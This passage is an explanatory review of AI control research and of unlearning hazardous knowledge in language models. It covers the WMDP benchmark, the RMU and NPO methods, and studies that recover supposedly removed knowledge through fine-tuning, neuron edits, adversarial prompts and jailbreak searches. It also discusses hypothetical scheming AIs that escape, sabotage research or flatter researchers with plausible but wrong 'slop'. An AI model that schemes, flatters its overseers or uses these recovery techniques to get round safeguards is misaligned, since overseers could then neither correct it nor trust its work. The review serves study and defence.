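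Redwood offered control as a safeguard alongside alignment. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both have failed. If each fails one time in five and the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 25. The failures are probably related, since a more capable model is harder to contain and may also be better at hiding bad motives, so the combined protection would be weaker. Redwood thought this protection was enough to justify investing at least about as much in control as in alignment. It also argued that control needed no fundamental breakthroughs and that, over the next eight years, it would be a much more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming.

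### Where control stops working

Redwood accepted from the start that control would fail for sufficiently powerful models. Control depends on people and weaker, more trusted AIs being able to judge what the strongest model is doing. As the capability gap grows, the precautions become less reliable or too expensive, and eventually nobody can tell whether the precautions are adequate.

It is less clear where that point lies. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, thinks its techniques would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admits the phrase is vague. Carlsmith argues that even partial barriers can matter, because they lower a rogue AI's chance of success and so make rebellion less attractive to it. He also hopes people could use each generation of trustworthy AI to help oversee the next, but if one generation's help is subtly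 bad, oversight of the next will be bad too.

So control can work for a limited period at best, and its value depends heavily on what developers do in that time. One plan, proposed by a defender of control in a comment on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, is to develop AIs that are trustworthy and capable enough to replace human safety researchers, but not superintelligent. That plan needs good alignment work, and the most serious criticism of control concerns that need.

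### The case against control research

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that control addresses a relatively small part of the danger. He simplifies the future into two stages, early transformative AI and superintelligence, and thinks most of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment comes from the second. The early AI's most important job is to help people align the superintelligence, and it can fail at that without having any hidden aims.

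In Wentworth's typical disaster, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine but is wrong. The company cannot test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. It believes the answer, goes ahead, and finds out too late that the answer was wrong. In other versions, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas, or the company's leaders never seriously ask for help. A monitor looking for sabotage would find nothing wrong in any of these cases.

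Someone objected that researchers could judge how good the AI was from its work on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth replied that an AI may make real breakthroughs in such fields and still produce slop about alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so a model does well by being right when they can check its answers, but it may do better by appealing to their biases when they can't. The AI's help may therefore be least reliable in alignment, where people need it most.

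Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations but did not think it showed that control should get less than, say, 20% of safety research. He argued that early AIs would make the situation much worse if they escaped or massively sabotaged research, and that preventing this seems good under a wide range of assumptions. For example, an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they could not control. He also said that control includes getting useful research out of a scheming model, though researchers had so far mostly studied preventing sudden catastrophes because that was simpler.

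This answers only part of the criticism. Shlegeris treats getting good research from a model that is not scheming as a separate problem, and that problem worries Wentworth most. But Wentworth also considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully. A risk of that size would justify a good deal of work even if superintelligence were more dangerous.

Eight months later Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

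### How much effort control deserves

Another commenter illustrated Wentworth's two stages with hypothetical numbers. In this example, humanity has a 10% chance of disaster from early AI and a 99% chance from superintelligence, and it must survive both. Spending a billion dollars on control would halve the first risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment would reduce the second to 98%.

| Extra spending | Survives early AI | Survives superintelligence | Survives both |
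|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of research are worth billions of dollars. But in this example alignment spending raises the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points and control spending by 0.05, so alignment achieves 18 times as much. If money or researchers are scarce, the numbers support Wentworth's priorities. The numbers are invented, though, and leave out the main benefit that Redwood claims for control. If control lets researchers safely use early AI to work on alignment, it also improves the odds at the second stage. Raising those odds from 1% to 2% would be enough to make control slightly better than alignment in this example.

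*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) argues that control complements alignment and should not be treated as a weaker substitute for it. Even a system that usually makes safe choices may need someone to halt or redirect it. This is a good reason to work on both, but it does not determine how to divide a limited budget between them.

Some critics think control could make matters worse, because if it prevents small disasters, people may never become alarmed enough to deal with the larger problem. Redwood's emphasis on catching models in the act partly answers this, since a documented sabotage attempt could cause alarm without a disaster. But the evidence would help only if the company took it seriously and told others about it.

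Companies could also use controlled AIs to build superintelligence faster, leaving alignment research as far behind as before. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he did not say it was wrong. One of the critics wanted control's supporters to also work for a pause in developing superintelligence. A defender pointed out that Redwood had never presented control as a complete plan and had warned companies to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent systems.

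The same critic feared that using surveillance and forced labour to get work out of large numbers of misaligned AIs might be a "moral horror". The defender sympathised, but thought that the techniques he had in mind wronged the AIs only if it is wrong to frustrate their desire to take over.

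## Unlearning aimed at hazardous knowledge, 2023 to 2024

In December 2023, the same month Redwood introduced AI control, scasper (2023) proposed another protection against models that misbehave or fall into the wrong hands. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, which BlueDot Impact later put on its reading list, scasper argued that developers of advanced AI for high-stakes uses should build models that know only what their job requires. Unlearning would serve to remove an ability, whichever records it came from, which is quite different from its legal purpose.

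### Why refusals are not enough

The case for unlearning starts from two failures of refusal training. By late 2023, jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had become so common that scasper stopped keeping a list of papers about them. Several research teams had also just shown that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. In one case ten examples were enough, and even harmless examples could weaken the training.

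Both failures are possible because refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. Large language models are very resistant to forgetting, and they tend to keep abilities that fine-tuning never rewards. The essay cites interpretability studies in which fine-tuning left the mechanisms from pretraining largely intact and added something like a thin wrapper around them. A jailbreak that gets past the wrapper can reach the knowledge underneath, unless the model never learned it or has actually forgotten it.

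Removing abilities may also help with failures that nobody has anticipated. A developer can train a model against a known jailbreak, but not against an unknown one or a hidden trigger planted in the training data. If the model cannot do the harmful thing, the developer does not need to know what would have triggered it. The loss of usefulness may also be small. An image generator, for example, can do almost everything people want without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

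Developers could limit a model to the abilities its task needs, or they could remove particular abilities and leave the rest. scasper listed possible methods for both, including careful selection of the training data. He thought this method was underrated but feared it might leave models too ignorant for many uses. He also set a demanding standard for success. A model without knowledge of bioterrorism should fail an exam on making new pathogens, even if the examiner uses an obscure language or a jailbreak, fine-tunes the model on a little related material, or lets it read relevant papers during the exam. Its activations should not reveal the answers either. It should be safer than an ordinary model told to pretend it knows nothing useful to bioterrorists, and it should still pass a school biology exam.

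Some readers doubted that a model is always safer knowing less. One pointed out that the laboratory skills for growing a pathogen are useful to vaccine makers as well as weapon makers, and that a model has to understand manipulation to notice when someone is manipulating it. Another feared that a model trained only on harmless information would be defenceless. This worry applies more to general subjects like deceit than to technical details, because a model can recognise and refuse a request for a nerve agent without knowing how to make one.

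Academic work on unlearning was mostly about individual training examples. For instance, a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked entrants to make an age-guessing model forget certain photographs of faces. A commenter called aog raised the harder problem of removing dangerous knowledge that a model can put together from many innocent sources, such as textbooks on biology and computer science. If the knowledge came from documents that a developer could identify, the developer could leave them out before training.

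Research on unlearning hazardous knowledge needed a test, and one reader suggested using fiction such as Harry Potter and Pokémon, which has clear boundaries and is harmless. scasper thought the clear boundaries might be a drawback, because unlearning that made people safer would probably have to deal with fields like biotechnology, and a test should show whether a method that removes knowledge of biotechnology also removes knowledge of mathematics and physics.

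### The WMDP benchmark

Three months later, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Much of the money went through Manifund, a website for funding research and charitable projects. The researchers asked for $280,000 and got the $190,000 that remained in the fund. Dan Hendrycks, who recommended the grant and advised the project, thought the timing was good because the US government had just asked its standards agency, NIST, to help develop standards for powerful dual-use models.

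AI companies and governments already had tests for dangerous knowledge, but they kept them private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop safeguards. The existing tests also covered only a few specific routes to misuse. A good public test on building weapons would be a study guide for people who want to build them, so the questions cover proxies, meaning knowledge that comes before or sits close to the dangerous knowledge. A model that lacks the preliminary knowledge is unlikely to be much help with the hazardous work that depends on it. The grant application gives the example of reverse genetics, a set of standard techniques in virus research that are not hazardous to know about in themselves but are required for some more hazardous work.

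The team then tried to remove anything too sensitive to publish. They dropped every question that subject experts flagged as worrying. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers also helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected sensitive biology questions as a private test and gave it to one small model before and after unlearning. Both times, the model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is the main evidence that the public questions work as proxies, and it is encouraging but limited to one model and one subject.

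According to the Center for AI Safety's repository *The WMDP Benchmark*, the team removed some cybersecurity questions in April 2024, after the benchmark's release, because they were too long to run conveniently. It also removed some biology questions with too little potential for misuse, after people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed them out.

Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. In 2024 GPT-4 scored 82.2% in biology, 55.3% in cybersecurity and 64.7% in chemistry. A high score is limited evidence of danger, because many biology questions came from freely available papers that were probably in the models' training data, and a model can memorise a fact without understanding it. Choosing the right answer also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a long project in which things go wrong. Low scores can mislead too, and Li and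 colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a "false sense of model safety" after unlearning.

Others objected that the real obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting equipment and materials, not knowledge. The team replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people get around practical obstacles.

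WMDP nevertheless became a standard test. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still used it, with one of the small models from the original experiments.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. RMU fine-tunes the model so that the activations for hazardous text become useless to later layers, while those for ordinary text change little.

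The researchers first choose a fairly early layer, ℓ, and keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. They also draw a random list of numbers, u, of the same length as the activations. Its entries start as random values between 0 and 1, and they scale the list so that its overall length is 1. It then works as a direction, which stays the same throughout training. Training tries to make two quantities, called losses, as small as possible. The first applies to hazardous text:

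forget loss = average over hazardous texts of (1/L_f) × Σ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

Here t is a token and L_f is the number of tokens in the text. M_updated(t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for that token in the model being trained. The researchers choose the number c, which sets how far along the direction u the activations should go. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Σ adds the results for all the tokens, and dividing by L_f gives the average per token. The loss is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless list, c·u.

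The second loss applies to ordinary text:

retain loss = average over ordinary texts of (1/L_r) × Σ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L_r is the number of tokens in the ordinary text, and M_frozen(t) is the list that the unchanged copy produces for the same token at the same layer. This loss is zero if training has not altered the model's activations on ordinary text at all. The total is

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

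where α sets how much protecting ordinary knowledge counts against disrupting hazardous knowledge.

To see what α does, suppose that activations have two entries rather than the thousands in a real model, that u is (0.6, 0.8) and that c is 6.5. The target for hazardous text is then (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token whose activations are currently (1, 0) adds 2.9² + 5.2², or about 35.5, to the total. If an ordinary token's activations were (1, 0) in the original model and are (1.1, 0) after some training, the squared difference is only 0.01, but multiplying it by an α of 1,200 adds 12 to the total. Training can therefore move the activations for hazardous text a long way only if it barely changes those for ordinary text.

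Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, the smallest of their three models. They used 300 and 350 for Yi-34B, and 300 and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. They set the layer ℓ to 7 in Zephyr and Mixtral and to 15 in Yi. To save memory, they changed weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it, and only in those layers' MLPs, where they thought the model stores its knowledge. They alternated between weight updates for biology and for cybersecurity.

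RMU does not use the WMDP questions in training, because the aim is to remove a whole area of knowledge using a limited sample of it. The hazardous texts were research papers for biology and passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for cybersecurity. A language model had rated each GitHub passage at least nine out of ten for detailed content on attacks. However, the biology papers included those the team had used to write its questions, which makes the test somewhat easier than one on material from other sources.

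The ordinary text was a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU worked better when the ordinary text had little in common with the hazardous text. The team had also assembled harmless texts on biology and computing, but training on such closely related material tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's view of the subject. When the team tested the method's components, they found that a random direction worked just as well, because CUT's effect came from making the activations much larger. This finding helps explain RMU, which changes three layers so that dangerous subjects produce a signal the rest of the network cannot use, rather than finding and erasing stored facts. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

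### How other methods differ

According to Xu and colleagues, most methods of this kind minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for forgetting and one for retaining, sometimes with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The methods differ mainly in the loss for forgetting.

Gradient ascent, which did badly on TOFU's fictional authors, works on the model's outputs. It reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text instead of raising it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as the average of log π_θ(y|x) over the forget set, where x is a prompt, y is the answer to forget, θ is the model's current weights, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. This loss has no lowest value, because each tenfold cut in the probability, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, lowers it by about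 2.3. Training therefore keeps reducing the probability after the model has stopped giving the answer, until the model produces gibberish about everything. Zhang and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse".

Their own method, NPO, adapts a technique for teaching models people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, shows a model pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. Its loss is

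NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

where π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the answer and β is a positive number that the researchers choose. Because of the added 1, the loss cannot fall below zero, and the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 1, the push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent. By the time the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at first, the push has fallen to 18% of that strength, and at a hundredth it has fallen to 2%. If β is very close to zero, the method behaves like gradient ascent again.

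Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple kind of classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point at a steady rate, while NPO moves it only by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. On TOFU, NPO with a loss for retained data was the only method they tried that could forget 20 of the 200 authors and keep most of the model's usefulness. With the weight on retained data adjusted, it could do the same for 90% of the authors. The resulting model answered questions about them in fluent sentences with the wrong details, much as a model that had never read about them might.

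These methods all change a model's weights without first locating the knowledge to be removed. Gradient ascent and NPO make chosen answers less likely, while RMU disrupts the model's processing before it produces an answer.

### The first results

In 2024, Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They did not target chemistry because they were less sure that removing it would be worth the damage to general abilities. They measured that damage with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

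| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The models' biology scores fell from well above the 25% expected from guessing to between six and nine points above it. Cybersecurity scores fell less, partly because they were lower to begin with. General knowledge scores dropped by at most two points, and scores on a conversation test judged by GPT-4 hardly changed.

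Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that removed the most biology knowledge still left the model with 43.8% accuracy on biology questions, and two of the three wrecked its ability to hold a conversation. The comparison slightly favors RMU, because two of the older methods were originally designed for image classifiers, and one of those was known to do badly when researchers lack most of the relevant training examples.

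The overall MMLU score also hides where the damage fell. A model can lose everything it knows about one subject in 57 and its average will barely move. The scores in subjects close to the unlearned material look quite different:

| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
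| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

After RMU, two of the models scored near chance on introductory virology, which is ordinary material for medical students. Scores on computer security fell by 20 to 38 points, though people who defend networks need that knowledge as much as attackers do. Scores on college biology and computer science held up much better, so RMU can separate a dangerous area from the broad field around it, but not from closely related subjects.

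RMU also damaged related knowledge when it was used to remove harmless subjects. After Li and colleagues used it to remove law from Zephyr, the model's score on the targeted law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Its score in jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score much less, from 45.6% to 41.2%. Li and colleagues suggested that approved researchers could keep access to models with the full knowledge, while everyone else used the unlearned version.

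They also tried to get the knowledge back. One test used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's activations. Probes trained on half of the questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half, whichever layer they used. Another test used the automated jailbreak from the robustness paper on BlueDot's reading list, which searches for a string of odd text that makes a model comply. The original Yi model complied within 50 steps of the search. With RMU applied, it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one specialised AI chip. The difference is impressive, but the test used only two prompts.

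Li and colleagues also applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, and then fine-tuned it on the hazardous cybersecurity texts. Its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered, and they said that RMU does not protect open-weight models. They meant it for companies that keep their weights private, which can let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning again before anyone uses the result. Even then, RMU's effectiveness depends on how hard people try to recover the knowledge, and other researchers soon began to test this.

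## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone: tests from 2024 to 2026

RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. The knowledge may have been removed from the weights, or it may still be there but suppressed, so that the model fails to give the answer. From 2024 onwards, researchers designed tests to distinguish removal from suppression, and they mostly found suppression.

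### What a low score can show

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing, so its score overstates its knowledge. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 30% therefore suggests that the model knows about 7% of the answers. By the same formula, Zephyr knew about 52% of the biology answers before unlearning and 8% afterwards, so the unlearning appears thorough.

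The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. Real models may rule out an implausible option or favour option A. For scores below 25%, the formula gives a negative share, which makes no sense as a measure of knowledge. A model that got only 5% of a long test right would have to know most of the answers to avoid them.

Even a perfect correction would only describe how the model answers when asked in a certain way. Testers often look only at the answer produced by taking the most likely word at each step, whereas chatbots usually pick among likely words with some randomness. *Leak@k*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that almost all existing unlearning methods failed once the models answered with this randomness, though many had looked successful without it. If a model reveals a fact in 5% of its answers, someone who asks 20 times has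 a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

An unlearned model might score low simply because it has learned to refuse dangerous questions. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested this on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, by switching off the internal signal associated with refusal. Only one version, a variant of RMU, was suitable for the full test. Of the others, three were too damaged to give meaningful results, one already refused very little, and one kept refusing some of the time. In the suitable version, the WMDP biology score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Refusal therefore probably does not explain that model's low score, though something else could still be blocking the knowledge.

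### Retraining on some facts and testing others

RMU itself probably obstructs access to hazardous knowledge by producing a meaningless signal on hazardous subjects. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, from a 2024 research training programme, researchers removed this "junk". The model became mostly coherent again on those subjects and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, though not all of it.

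That experiment depended on knowing how RMU works. A more general test is to fine-tune an unlearned model on the forgotten facts and see how quickly they come back. But fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts, so a correct answer afterwards may only show that the model has learned the fact again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

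The researchers chose facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 facts), and tested it on the remaining 157. If unlearning has removed the facts, retraining on the 628 should not help the model recover the other 157. If unlearning has only trained the model not to state facts of this kind, retraining on some of them may undo that training and bring back the rest.

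Deeb and Roger also gave an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a developer had trained a model on texts giving that date. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two dates the model had originally learned. Let θ be the weights after training, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the correct answer. The condition is

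I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Accuracy on the last fifth of the facts gives a practical estimate. High accuracy means that the information must still be in the weights. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a better way of getting the information out might exist.

They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on material to keep, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from WMDP (after they filtered out overlapping questions), MMLU, a list of twentieth-century events and a set of invented birthdays. They used plain text for the unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the tests. They set the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%.

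For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining both models is sensible, because practice with the question format may help either of them. But the rate does not correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, for a recovery rate of 88%. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to 73% and 61%, and the recovery rate to about 83%. Without the correction, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 31%, since it would score 25% by guessing. A rate of 83% is still most of the knowledge, so the correction does not change the conclusion.

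Stronger unlearning damaged the model without removing the facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to retain had fallen to 25%, but its knowledge of the historical dates still came back after retraining.

Deeb and Roger used the birthdays to run two checks. First, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-back ones was 31.2%, not far above chance, so the retraining was not teaching the model the answers. Second, they built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least when it is hidden in this way.

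The main exception also came from the birthdays. When the model had learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, close to what guessing would produce. It was still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests like TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then remove them, may overstate how well unlearning works on real hazardous knowledge.

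Their test also has limits. It needs independent facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. It might also miss knowledge if the unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering one fact would then not uncover the others. In a follow-up to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, they warned that the test would be much harder to apply to a model that resists fine-tuning in general, since such a model might fail to recover its knowledge because it has become hard to train.

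### Looking inside the unlearned models

With support from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied whether individual neurons, the simple processing nodes in a network, are useful for safety work. In one case study in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they looked directly for hidden knowledge in publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

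A press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), explains that the researchers scored the 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual format, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%. For the other score, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

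The 14 models may still have lost some of that knowledge. Right answers may be worded more plausibly than wrong ones, in which case even a model with no training in cybersecurity would rank them first more than a quarter of the time. In the other nine models, unlearning may have removed more of the knowledge, or it may have hidden it in a way this measure did not detect.

Examining the neurons gave stronger evidence because it showed how the knowledge was hidden. With some methods, text about cybersecurity set off activity that scrambled the model's calculations, while other text did not. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. These methods also looked the most successful in the usual multiple-choice format.

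With other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, the right answer still seemed to form partway through the model's layers, but layers near the output then suppressed it. 新智元 reports that these methods worked through neurons that were already active on every kind of text, making them 3 to 50 times as active. With TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, the increase was sometimes several hundredfold.

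Each of these models has about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, the researchers returned only a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers moved back to first place. Those neurons seem unlikely to have held the answers for more than a few facts, because in a companion study most single facts involved between 44 and 273 neurons. In another experiment, the researchers found that two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT (the forerunner of RMU), had shifted a model's internal signals on cybersecurity questions in one consistent direction. When they cancelled that shift, the right answer came first on 72–84% of the questions, up from 32–47%. Cancelling a single shift could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

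*Erase or Hide?* (ICLR 2026) similarly found that common unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which suppress the target knowledge without erasing it. Later training can weaken these neurons and let much of the knowledge resurface. The paper proposes a method, Ssiuu, that discourages such neurons from forming during unlearning, and reports that it held up better than strong alternatives under further training.

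### Asking the questions differently

All of these tests except *Leak@k* required access to the model's weights or internal activations. A team from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst instead tried to recover forgotten facts with prompts alone. They described the work in an August 2026 paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, and publicised it on 30 November in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

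The Microsoft study compared six unlearning methods using TOFU's 200 fictional authors and a small version of Llama 3.2 with about three billion weights. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, lists the methods. Four change the weights by fine-tuning: RMU, NPO and two relatives of NPO called SimNPO and AltPO. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, don't change the weights but add something to the prompt to make the model behave as if it had forgotten. The fine-tuning methods did better when there was a lot to forget.

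On TOFU's standard questions, several of the fine-tuning methods reached a forget quality above 0.91, meaning the benchmark's test showed no clear difference from the retraining baseline.

The team then put the methods that had done well through eight sets of adversarial prompts, meaning prompts written to draw the facts out. Another language model gave each answer a leakage score, and an answer above 0.2 counted as a leak. The results were much worse than the standard scores suggested:

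| Model | Share of adversarial answers that leaked |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 87.5% |
| Unlearned by fine-tuning, best result | 72.8% |
| Unlearned by fine-tuning, worst result | 84.3% |

Unlearning reduced leaks by 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points, so even the best method prevented only about one leak in six. This result is more striking because the model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger had found that facts learned that way were easier to remove with two of their three methods.

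The exact percentages depend on the 0.2 threshold, which probably counts some answers that revealed only part of a fact. Interpreting them also requires knowing how often a model that had never learned about the authors would pass the threshold. Such a model should rarely pass, but it may occasionally do so by correctly guessing an author's nationality or genre. This is a reason to pay more attention to the small gap between the unlearned and original models than to the widely reported 84.3%.

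According to 何, prompts that falsely claimed official authority produced the most leakage, at 86.6% on average, while multiple-choice prompts produced the least, at 45% to 70%. WMDP consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, which would be one of the less revealing formats if the same pattern held for hazardous knowledge.

In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts (about 3%) produced a leak. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a model trained to forget Harry Potter gave facts about the books when asked in Russian. But a model can learn about Harry Potter from plenty of Russian text in pretraining, whereas TOFU's fictional authors appear only in a set of English questions and answers. The model may never have been good at recalling those facts in other languages, in which case the low figure tells us little about unlearning.

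### The criticism of benchmarks, and of the criticism

These results support Yoon, Jun and No's complaint about benchmarks that count wrong answers as forgetting. Methods that block the expected answer score best on these benchmarks, so researchers develop methods that are better at blocking it. But a model that had never seen the forget set might still give a partly correct answer from general knowledge.

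Yoon, Jun and No's criticism applies to some benchmarks more than others. MUSE, a benchmark with six measures, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one when it tests for privacy leaks, but otherwise counts less overlap with the original text as better forgetting. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, includes adversarial prompts but no retrained model. In their view, it therefore tests how well suppression holds up, which is useful for safety as long as nobody takes a good result as proof that the knowledge was removed.

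*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and MUSE all use prompts chosen in advance. A real attacker who knew which unlearning method a developer had used could instead look for that method's weak points. The survey found no standard benchmark for attackers who can also inspect the weights, and no standard evaluation that reliably separates suppression from real forgetting.

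Most benchmarks also treat facts as separate items, though people and models can often work out one fact from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested this with facts from large encyclopaedic datasets. Models could often infer an apparently erased fact from related knowledge, and even related facts they were unsure about could help. Deeb and Roger excluded this kind of inference because they wanted to know whether a particular fact was still in the weights. A developer worried about misuse has to consider it, because an attacker can use a step whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

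Benchmarks can also miss damage to harmless knowledge. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) searched for questions that the original model could answer and the unlearned one could not. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of their test questions. Standard tests of general ability had not revealed these gaps. Because the researchers had searched for such failures, the figure does not mean that the model had lost 98.7% of its knowledge.

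Feng, Xu and colleagues question whether the recovery tests show unlearning to be shallow. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, they argue that some of the tests give the model substantial new information and so reteach it what it had forgotten. They also found that results varied greatly between tasks, which makes it risky to generalise from one task. The team includes three of the five people who created TOFU, so the criticism comes partly from people who have built an unlearning test themselves.

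Their first objection is a good reason to prefer Deeb and Roger's design, in which retraining should not teach the model the test answers. It has little force against the Anthropic experiments that changed a few dozen neurons or cancelled one shift. Prompts can also supply information, so the Microsoft results would be less convincing if the adversarial prompts revealed parts of the answers. The second objection applies more widely, because Deeb and Roger got very different results for birthdays and for facts from pretraining, and the Anthropic study covered only cybersecurity.

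### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require complete removal. Making the information hard to access may be enough. Many of the findings about hidden knowledge involve attacks, such as changing a model's neurons, that outsiders cannot carry out when a company keeps its weights private.

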